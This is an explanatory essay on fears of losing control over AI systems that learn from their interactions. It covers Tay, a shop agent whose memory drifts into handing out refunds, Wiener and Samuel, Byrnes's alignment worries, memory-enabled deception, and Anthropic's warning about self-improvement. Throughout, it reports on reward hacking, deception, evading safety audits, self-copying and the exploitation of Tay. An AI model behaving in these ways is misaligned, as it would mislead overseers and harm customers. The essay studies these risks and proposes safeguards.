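# Should people fear losing control of AI systems that learn from their own interactions?

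## What self-adapting AI systems are and what losing control of them means

A self-adapting AI system is one whose own interactions lastingly change how it behaves. Most large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not work like this. After the developer trains and releases a model, it stays the same until the developer releases another. A system that keeps changing after release is harder to vouch for, because it may later behave differently from how it did when engineers tested it. People disagree about whether this should frighten anyone, and the answer depends partly on facts about present systems and partly on what people mean by losing control.

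A classic example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and expected it to improve through conversation. According to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020), Tay saved its conversations in a database and trained itself on each new one as it came in. Users realised this and began sending it abusive messages. Tay was soon posting that Hitler was right and that feminists should burn in hell. Microsoft took it offline about sixteen hours after the launch, when it had sent more than 96,000 tweets.

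It is unclear how much of this Tay had learned. The Verge (2016) found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, produced by a game in which a user typed "repeat after me" and Tay posted whatever came next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, was refused, and then used the game. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who examined the bot from outside, concluded that its scripted behaviour came from an older open-source chatbot library, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* blames poor quality checks for leaving the game in. If the game was scripted, the copying itself involved no learning. However, Rivas and colleagues, who rely on press reports, write that Tay also added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary.

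Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". This is weak evidence that Tay learned from its users, because Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, and the line could have come from there. The tweets also didn't express a consistent outlook. The Verge found that Tay had called feminism a cancer and professed love for it within the same fifteen hours. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that the program recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words, and that "learning" was hardly the term for it. Microsoft did use the term in its statement, which attributed the bad responses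 to what some people had been saying to Tay "as it learns".

Microsoft was able to stop Tay. Staff deleted tweets and then withdrew the bot. When engineers put it back online by mistake on 30 March and it began posting one sentence over and over, they withdrew it again. But Microsoft had not foreseen the problem. It had run user studies and stress tests, and Xiaoice, a similar bot in China, had held about 40 million conversations without major trouble. Conversations on Twitter were different, and the tests had not covered them.

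### Frozen models and the four places of change

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, with a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The program computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights get their values in training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Further training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to act within its instructions. The developer then normally freezes the weights.

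A frozen model can seem to learn during a conversation. If a user mentions her name at the start, the model can still use it ten messages later, because the text it uses to compute each next word includes the whole conversation. The next user's conversation starts without that text, and the model's numbers are unchanged.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) give a similar definition in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser or a database. They count an agent as self-evolving if its changes come from its own experience, persist, and alter what it does later, and if it has some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. They add that full self-evolution without human involvement is still an aspiration. Their requirement of initiative would exclude Tay, which took in whatever people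 sent it. The wider definition, which includes Tay, is more useful for questions of control, because an operator whose system has changed for the worse has much the same problem whether the system sought out the experience or users supplied it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts that can change: the model (that is, its weights), the memory, the tools and the workflow, meaning the order in which the agent does things. They write the four together as θ and describe every kind of change with one rule:

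θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the step-by-step record of an interaction; r is the feedback on it, which may come from outside or from the agent's own assessment; and f is the procedure that uses the record, the feedback and the agent's old parts to produce its new parts, θ′. After the next task, the rule applies again, starting from θ′. The changed agent therefore produces the record used for the next change, so an early mistake can contribute to later ones. The designer tries to choose f so that the agent scores as high as possible over the whole run of tasks. That score normally measures performance, and it reflects safe conduct only to the extent that the feedback does.

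Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and the feedback is the star rating that customers leave after a chat.

The agent's memory changes first. After each chat, the agent stores a note of what it did and what rating followed. Before a new chat, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the text that the model works from. Customers who get their money back leave five stars, so the notes fill up with highly rated refunds, until the agent offers refunds to people who only wanted to know where their parcel was. Shao and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call deployment-time reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success while failing the purpose behind it. The model's weights stay the same throughout. A manager can read the memory, because it consists of ordinary sentences, and can delete it, after which the agent goes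 back to its old behaviour. But there may be no note saying "give refunds away", because each note accurately reports a satisfied customer and the bad habit comes from the notes taken together.

Tools are software the agent can use. The shop's agent might write a small program that looks up order histories, then reuse it in a setting where it exposes someone else's data. It might also adopt a useful program from a public code repository, along with hidden code that leaks customer records. Shao and colleagues describe both kinds of danger. A programmer with enough time and skill can read the code, spot the problem and remove the program, but this does not recover records that have already leaked.

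The workflow is easier to inspect. Suppose the agent drafts a reply, has another model check it against the shop's refund policy, and then sends it. An automatic search for better workflows may remove the check because replies then arrive sooner and earn better ratings. AFlow, one of the systems that Shao and colleagues tested, does this type of search. It writes workflows as code, tries variants, and uses the results to guide the next attempts. Removing the check may change only a few lines, which anyone who reads code can follow, and the shop can restore the old file. But someone has to look at the code and understand what the check was for.

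An agent's weights may change because the shop lets it train on its own chats, or because it trains on exercises it produces itself. Shao and colleagues examined a model that alternately sets and solves coding problems, and a computer-using agent that picks out its recent failures and practises on them. An engineer can compare the weights before and after training and see which of the billions of numbers have changed, but present methods cannot reliably show from those numbers whether the agent has become too free with refunds. The shop has to test the agent's behaviour, and it will test only the situations that somebody thought of. In ordinary retraining, engineers also choose the examples and can include some that strengthen refusals. Shao and colleagues point out that self-training gives people much less control over the data. The shop can undo the change by returning to an earlier saved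 version, called a rollback, if it kept a copy, but it then loses anything useful the agent has learned since.

A change can also move from the agent's memory into the model's weights. If the shop trains the model on chats in which the agent was already handing out refunds, the habit becomes part of the weights. A manager could have removed it before the training by deleting it from the memory, but clearing the memory afterward no longer works. An operator who relies on reading and deleting notes therefore needs to know whether the model has been trained on chats that those notes influenced.

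Tay's users were hostile, but the shop's agent went wrong even with friendly ones. Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for harmful change that arises from an agent's own process of improvement and needs no attacker. They report finding it in all four places.

### What losing control means

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two official definitions of "loss of control" that differ considerably. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". One could argue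 that Microsoft lost control of its chatbot Tay for a few hours under the European definition, since it could not reliably direct what Tay posted. This clearly was not a loss of control under the Report's definition, because Microsoft could regain control by switching Tay off.

The Report's 2026 edition keeps the idea of systems operating outside human control, according to the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a July 2026 research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, focuses more on the approach to that state. It treats capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as early warnings of losing it, and describes them as already a major challenge to safety testing. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability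 to detect that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Chin and colleagues criticize this literature for discussing loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They also hold that control comes at different levels and belongs to particular people, so one party can have it while another has lost it. The shop's manager may have firm control over whether the agent runs at all but none over what it pays out in refunds, while a customer whose records have leaked controls neither.

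Their loop helps to separate three conditions that a learning system can bring about.

- **People did not predict the behaviour.** The agent begins to offer unwanted refunds; the manager sees it in the weekly accounts and clears the memory. The sensing worked, if a little late, and so did the intervention. Most software surprises its makers in this way now and then.
- **People cannot correct the behaviour in time.** Engineers find the leaking tool and delete it, but the records went out the night before. Tay belongs here too, since its tweets had reached their readers before Microsoft acted. Speed counts for a great deal in such cases, and an agent that changes after every conversation can outrun a review that takes place once a month.
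- **People can no longer correct the behaviour at all.** Nobody can stop the system or bring back an earlier version of it. Copies may be running on machines that the owner cannot reach, or the system may act in ways that defeat attempts to change it.

This last condition can also arise without the machine resisting. Barrett and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system's behaviour undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A shop that dismissed its service staff years ago and has nobody left who understands the agent might be unable to correct it in practice, even though the off switch still works.

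*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research report written for policymakers, also has three degrees, which it names Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. They rank events by damage and by whether people can recover. Bounded loss covers great damage or suffering that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss is permanent and means human extinction. It helps to judge damage and recoverability separately, because how frightening a learning system is depends on both how hard it is to correct and what it has been given to do. A shop that could not stop its agent from habitually giving refunds would go bankrupt, but the damage would be limited to the shop. If an agent runs a hospital's drug supply, a fault that engineers repair within an hour could kill people.

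Engineers have long experience of controlling dangerous systems, but not all of it applies to self-adapting AI. Barrett and colleagues observe that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents trace back to a broken component, in systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new abilities. They also stress that harm can occur while every part works as intended. The shop's agent is a fair example, because its memory stored and retrieved what it should, and the ratings went up.

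### Self-adaptation and recursive self-improvement

AI that changes itself often makes people think of a larger prospect, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Barrett and colleagues list it, along with the "intelligence explosion" that might follow, among the routes to catastrophe that writers on existential risk discuss. People can easily confuse it with what the shop's agent does.

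Self-adaptation and recursive self-improvement differ in their relation to the update rule f, the procedure that turns experience into change. In the shop, people wrote f, and it stays the same while the agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights change. The agent could spend years getting better at handling complaints without getting any better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to work on f or on designing an entirely new model. For example, an AI could find a better training method, which produces a system that finds a still better one. Either process can occur without the other. Tay adapted to its users but never worked on its own design. A company could have a frozen model write the code and run the experiments for its successor, freeze that successor too, and repeat the process, without any of the models learning from use.

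Learning from interactions and recursive self-improvement overlap when a system can edit the procedure by which it learns. They also overlap when an agent learns from doing AI research, because practice then makes it better at building AI. Gao and colleagues place self-evolving agents on a path from today's language models to a hypothetical artificial superintelligence. The far end of their scale is "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and rebuilds itself with no human help. The path is conceptual, not a measured trend. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not yet fully address systems that recursively improve themselves or modify their own training. The shop's agent therefore provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion, and arguments about an intelligence explosion don't help much in deciding whether the shop should let its agent keep notes.

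### Three views and the questions between them

Some people fear self-adapting systems because a system that keeps changing after testing could drift, or act, in ways that stop its overseers from correcting it. Others think this fear is premature because present systems learn too little and too unreliably from their interactions to escape human control. A third view is that people should establish ways to control these systems now, while they are weak, whatever they expect of stronger ones.

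These views can overlap. Someone can think today's systems are harmless and still want safeguards in place before anyone builds more capable ones. People who hold these views disagree mostly about four questions.

The first question is how well systems learn from their interactions now. The answer must distinguish storing notes from acquiring new abilities, because a product can have an excellent memory and still be no more capable a year after its release. If lasting gains in ability are small, there is a strong case that the fear is premature for now, and the question becomes how long those gains will stay small.

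Even a system that learns weakly can learn unsafe behaviour. The shop's agent needed little intelligence to pick up its refund habit. So it also matters whether learning from experience weakens safe behaviour, in particular the refusals and limits that safety training put there. If it regularly does, there is reason to worry about quite modest systems, though more about accidents and abuse than about machines escaping their owners.

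Another question is whether a learning system would come to resist correction. Researchers use the term "corrigibility" for a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Neither Tay nor the shop's agent resisted correction. The most serious fears are about a system that does, and justifying them requires explaining how learning from ordinary tasks would produce one.

The remaining question is whether people can, in practice, check and undo changes. A company could require each change to its agent to pass a check, called an update gate, before it takes effect, and keep old versions for a rollback. If such measures work at a tolerable cost, they address much of the fear and support the case for putting control first. If they fail for changes in the weights, or if agents change faster than anyone can test them, establishing control early will be harder than its advocates hope.

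## The case for fearing systems that learn from their own interactions

People feared learning machines long before language models existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and so must always stay under their command. His best evidence was a program that played checkers.

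### Wiener and the checkers players

The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored each possible move with a fixed formula. They multiplied quantities such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces could move by numbers the programmer had chosen, then played the move with the highest total. A learning program also kept a record of past games. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which multipliers best matched the games it had won rather than lost, and resumed with those. In the update rule from Shao and colleagues, the games are the record τ, the wins and losses are the feedback r, and the programmer wrote f.

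Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is a strong phrase for what had happened, because although the programmer could no longer foresee the moves, he had chosen the factors that the program considered and could still switch it off. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written such a program, rejected Wiener's conclusion.

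Wiener's point about time has lasted better. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory's off switch works, but the owner learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and the unsaleable bottles bankrupt him.

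Wiener also worried that people would give learning machines the wrong purpose. He expected armies to use such machines to decide when to launch missiles, and to train them on war games because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may learn a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the nation. He wrote that people should therefore be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His advice was for machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that nobody can intervene before they have finished. That description fits an agent that leaks customer records, but not a checkers program or the online shop's refund habit, which a manager can spot in the weekly accounts.

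Several modern arguments apply these worries to AI. They give good reasons to expect some systems to behave badly, but they need further assumptions to show a loss of control in the strict sense, where people can no longer correct the system at all. These assumptions differ between arguments.

### Tests that go out of date

Developers do most of their safety testing before they release a model. A partner at the law firm Trilegal argued in a 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that this will stop making sense if models keep updating their weights in use. The columnist reasons that testing before release works because the weights do not change afterwards. A model that keeps learning may soon differ greatly from the one the developer tested, so the test shows only what the model could do at the time. Regulators face a related problem because they estimate a model's capability from its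 size or the computing power used to train it. A small model that learns a great deal in use could become dangerous while staying below every regulatory threshold.

The columnist imagines a law firm's model that learns from every opinion and correction until it is exceptionally good at finding loopholes, including ones that criminals could use. A hospital's model might become expert in treatments that kill without detection, since learning which treatments to avoid also involves learning which ones are deadly. The evidence for such rapid learning is a 2025 MIT experiment in which a fairly small model wrote its own training notes and went from solving none of a set of test puzzles to over 70% of them. However, solving puzzles is very different from devising an undetectable poisoning, and a hospital's records mostly describe attempts to keep people alive.

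The argument also applies to agents that store memories without changing their weights. The columnist excludes these because preferences that a user asks a frozen model to remember never become part of the model. But DeChant (2025), a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that nobody can know before deployment which memories an agent will collect, since they depend on what people and other agents do around it. Researchers have also shown that enough examples in the text a model reads can override its safety training, and DeChant suggests that a handful of retrieved memories could have the same effect by accident. Testing an agent with an empty memory therefore does not establish how it will behave after customers have used it for a year.

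However, when a test is out of date, people don't know how the system now behaves, but they can still test it again or go back to the version they tested. They lose control only if, between tests, the system learns to defeat those measures or does something that nobody can undo, and the columnist doesn't claim that it will. The columnist proposes making businesses that deploy such models strictly liable for the harm the models cause. The developer's liability would end once it had built guardrails that survive further learning, much as an electricity company's ends at the meter. The columnist wants strict liability to make businesses careful, which assumes that they can still control what they run.

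### Feedback that replaces the intended aim

The online shop's refund habit was a case of reward hacking. The general argument is that such failures grow with learning, because the system keeps getting better at whatever the feedback measures. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, has argued this forcefully. He was replying to two pioneers of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward.

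In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience. They think that useful human writing to train on is running out, and that it cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proving system. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in a similar way from the world, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam marks, sales or heart rates. The agents would rely less on experts who judge an action before seeing its effects, because an agent can't discover a better strategy that the expert doesn't recognize.

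A single measurement is plainly too crude a goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that can itself learn. Suppose a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness. They would have a neural network compute the reward, but a simple sum shows the idea:

R = a × (heart-rate score) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps walked)

The assistant learns to act in ways that raise R. Meanwhile, a second process adjusts a, b and c to raise the user's reported satisfaction. If the assistant makes her walk until she is exhausted, she complains, the second process lowers c, and the assistant eases off.

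Silver and Sutton think learning from experience could make AI systems safer than fixed ones in some ways. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. They suggest that if the machine's reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change its goal before that happened. They also expect the physical world to slow AI self-improvement, because even a well-designed drug needs trials that take time. But they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

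In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from its own interactions, but thinks the safety plan will fail. An AI rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction can force or manipulate her into reporting satisfaction. He thinks adjusting the settings a, b and c won't help if a capable system would do something dangerous under every available setting.

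He also raises a problem called goal misgeneralization. Agents of this type receive their reward only after they act, so they judge each plan by a learned estimate of it. The estimate comes from past situations and may be badly wrong in new ones. The agent usually corrects it after a bad result, but if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward, the correction comes too late. This resembles the problem with Wiener's fast and irrevocable machine, except that here the agent's own learning is too slow.

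The main question is whether people can keep correcting such a system as it becomes more capable. Silver and Sutton expect to fix bad rewards gradually, by trial and error. Byrnes accepts that this works today and will work for some time. When an agent finds a loophole in a game, engineers turn it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this method to stop working once a system plans well enough to anticipate what the engineers will do and prepare for it, for instance by hiding its intentions. People also disagree about whether ordinary learning would give a system any reason to do that.

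Byrnes is right about the more modest danger. The refund habit required no clever planning, and asking customers how satisfied they were would not have stopped it, since their satisfaction caused it. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on the reward distinguishing a contented user from a manipulated one, but they do not explain how it would. Byrnes also claims that, without techniques nobody has yet invented, people could be "all-but-certain" that a kind-seeming agent of this type was only pretending. He has much less support for this claim, because he is reasoning from how the algorithms of agents that don't exist yet would work, and he reports no experiment on them. He exempts today's language models because he thinks they take most of their behaviour from human text, though he sees small and growing amounts of callous behaviour in models shaped more by reinforcement learning.

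One possible remedy is to reward only short-term results. Byrnes points to MONA, a method from a team at Google DeepMind, where Silver worked at the time. It aims to prevent long-term strategies that people do not understand. Byrnes thinks short horizons might well reduce the danger but would also remove the long-term planning that attracts Silver and Sutton to these agents. A company would have to give up some of its product's usefulness to make it safer.

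A system can develop the refund habit through memory alone. Byrnes's more serious scenario needs a system that has learned through reinforcement to make ambitious plans, and in the designs he discusses, this learning changes the system's weights. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, he expects open-ended autonomous learning to create another set of severe problems, separate from those of choosing a reward.

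### Memory that carries plans from one session to the next

A frozen model with no memory would struggle to keep up a long deception. If it lies to its operator on Monday, it has no record of the lie on Tuesday. DeChant argues that episodic memory, the memory of particular events the agent took part in, would remove this limitation. A program can tell simple lies without it, such as denying wrongdoing whenever anyone asks, but an agent that pursues a plan in several stages has to keep track of what it has done and told people.

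DeChant's evidence comes from an experiment that put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. The model deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for writing down its reasoning. DeChant calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, but the experiment mainly suggests that room to reason makes deception easier. It shows less about whether memories kept for weeks do the same.

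Memory could also help an agent learn about its overseers. DeChant suggests that an agent might notice patterns in the timing and content of safety audits and use them to avoid detection. A model that sees only one conversation can't compare audits this way and can look for signs of a test only in that conversation.

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) is concerned about changes in an agent's beliefs as well as its plans. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without becoming any kinder. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might later conclude, and remember, that some AI systems count as people. Its values would be the same, but it might object when its owner deleted another agent. Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent this kind of learning without also preventing useful learning,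 because the things worth remembering are those that change what an agent does. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* contains a similar warning that an AI which rarely or never schemes when a company first deploys it might start to scheme consistently as its long-term memories are updated.

The evidence for this was thin when Herd wrote in April 2025. He knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed memory he had in mind. He mentioned reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, but said he had neither studied them closely nor reproduced them. He recommended experiments, which he thought researchers could start immediately with the limited memory systems they already had.

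A good memory does not give an agent a reason to deceive anyone. The agent that DeChant imagines evading audits is already misaligned or working for someone malicious. Herd describes how a change of belief might give an agent a reason to deceive, but its owners would lose control only if they also missed the change or could not reverse it. Memory gives them a fairly good chance of noticing and reversing the change. DeChant observes that an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history is available only in its memory, so its owners can withhold that history from it.

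DeChant recommends four principles for keeping this advantage. People should be able to interpret the agent's memories, add or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit its memories, because it might otherwise improve its score by falsifying the record of what it did.

An agent would find it hard to hide a plan in a memory that met these conditions, if somebody checked it. But DeChant expects developers to compress memories to save space, and people may then have to rely on summaries. A developer might also train the memories into the weights, and researchers cannot yet reliably delete information from weights. So the argument applies to agents that have only a memory, but it is most worrying when people cannot or do not read that memory.

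### Copies that learn in different places

When a developer tests a frozen model, the results apply to every customer who uses it, but they may not if each customer's copy goes on learning. The law firm and the hospital in the Mint column could start with the same model and end up with very different ones. If ten thousand businesses each ran a copy that updated once a week, there would be 520,000 versions in a year. Each business could inspect its own copy, but nobody would inspect every version, and the developer might not be allowed to see any of them because they would have learned from confidential files.

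The number of copies matters even if each is quite safe. Suppose that every copy has the same small probability p of going seriously wrong during a year, and that the copies fail independently. The probability that at least one of n copies does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in ten thousand and ten thousand copies, this comes to about 63%.

The developer could avoid the divergence by having all the copies learn together. DeChant notes that agents with the same memories would behave more predictably, but that separate memories would help stop dangerous information from spreading. With shared learning, inspectors would again have a single system to examine, but a mistake it learned in one place would appear in every copy.

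Divergence alone is therefore a weak reason to fear catastrophe. If a law firm's copy goes wrong, the firm can shut it down, and copies that learned from other businesses may not have the same fault. Divergence becomes a serious threat if one bad copy can do irreparable harm, or can pass on what it has learned before anyone notices. Copies can diverge through either memory or weights, but memory is easier to supervise. If memories are stored as notes in ordinary language, a program could search thousands of copies for worrying notes, with customers' permission, but no equally reliable search exists for weights.

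### Systems that build their successors

A more prominent warning came in June 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is about recursive self-improvement, mainly argues that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. It was written by Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, according to Isidore's CNN report *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*. They stressed that "we are not there yet" and that such systems are not inevitable.

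Their evidence concerns Anthropic's own work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose the research goals, and Claude's judgement about goals remained much weaker than its ability to carry out a well-defined experiment. In one test, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this overstates how Claude compares with researchers in general, because the company deliberately selected moments when people had chosen badly. The figures also come from a company describing its own product, and Isidore reports that it had filed to sell shares to the public at the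 time.

Much of this fear does not apply to a system that only adapts itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes the prospect of each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement". Each generation might then be better at AI research than the last, but the shop's agent does no AI research.

The problem of review does carry over to businesses whose agents rewrite their notes and tools all day. Anthropic expects human review to limit the pace of AI development if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company already uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes. When tested on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, so it is useful as an additional check but inadequate on its own. Businesses with self-modifying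 agents will also be tempted to rely on automated review. Clark asked on CNN how people could keep control of "fleets of scientists" larger and faster than any before them. The same question applies to fleets of customer-service agents, although each of them can do less damage.

A self-adapting system is in one way harder to supervise than a series of successor models. A company can freeze a new model and test it before release, but an agent that learns after every conversation keeps changing unless its operator freezes it for testing. Anthropic's proposed remedy also suits successor models better. Scientific American reports that the company wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, and that Clark called for a "brake pedal". But a pause in building new models would not stop agents already in use from learning. Their operators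 would have to turn off the learning separately.

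## The case that the fear is premature

Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Samuel denied that a machine that learns from experience had any purposes of its own, though he knew the subject well. The article *Arthur Samuel* credits him with the best work between 1949 and the late 1960s on making computers learn from experience. His checkers program, which sometimes played against itself, began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

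### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intention it seems to have is either the programmer's own or a "subsidiary" one, derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

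This is a good reply to one kind of fear, that learning by itself creates a will. Samuel's program got better at checkers without developing any other goal, and nothing in its learning would have led it to resist being switched off.

But "put in" has two meanings. Samuel put in the rules by which the program learned, but not the moves that beat him, or he would have foreseen them. The online shop's refund agent also fits his description. The shop gave it the aim of earning high ratings, and giving refunds away was a subsidiary intention that followed from that aim under the shop's own rules, though nobody at the shop wanted it. Samuel's argument establishes who is responsible for what a machine does, but not whether those people can foresee it or will like it. Even the agent that Byrnes fears, which hides its plans from engineers to protect its reward, could be following a subsidiary intention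 in Samuel's sense.

Samuel held to his view as he aged. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as "largely unjustified". In the same comments, though, he endorsed Wiener's remark, from a calmer period, that the danger of machines is that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A shop that judges its agent by star ratings has built one of its own shortcomings into the agent. The two men disagreed less about what could go wrong than about who was to blame, and Samuel objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

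People who call the fear premature today may mean that current systems barely learn after release, that people decide what a system learns and when, or that learning makes a system safer than leaving it fixed. They rarely argue about whether machines have wills. They often treat the three claims as one argument, although the claims are in tension. Someone who thinks learning makes systems safer will want systems to learn more, which would make the first claim untrue.

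### How little systems learn after release

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave the best-known account of this weakness in June 2025. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated them five out of ten and was bothered that they did not improve with practice (Patel, 2025). His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what worked, but he could only rewrite a model's instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a longer set of written instructions. He called it a "huge huge problem" that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release without losing earlier abilities.

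The models did improve within a session. Once Patel had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, a model could suggest good ones, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. Written summaries preserved only some of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often reverse an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary had left out the reason. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could nonetheless let a system function as if it were learning on the job, without changes to its weights, but it describes its own training method as an untested sketch.

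Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later told Patel on the podcast that Patel was right to emphasize continual learning. His agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because he wants to build the ability that they both think is missing. Sutskever also said he thought machines could learn as well as people do, and he described a possible first product as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

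Adam Zweiger co-led the MIT experiment in which a model wrote its own training notes. He said in MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off". His team's model gradually got worse at earlier tasks as it absorbed new information, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Two people at Anthropic were much more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes both men but does not say what Amodei's evidence was, so outsiders have little basis for judging his claim.

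The two sides may also mean different things by solving the problem, so Douglas and Patel could both end 2026 believing they had been right. Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a person would. He gave even odds of AI learning this well, in any white-collar job, by 2032. A solution could satisfy Douglas and still fall well short of Patel's standard. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level would perhaps take another five to ten years.

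They differ more deeply on whether present models lack something essential. Patel saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to them. In a reply to Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap is one of degree, since models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but are improving at both. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer quotes, expects that making systems bigger will be enough to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". If he is right, the claim that systems barely learn could become false without an announced breakthrough.

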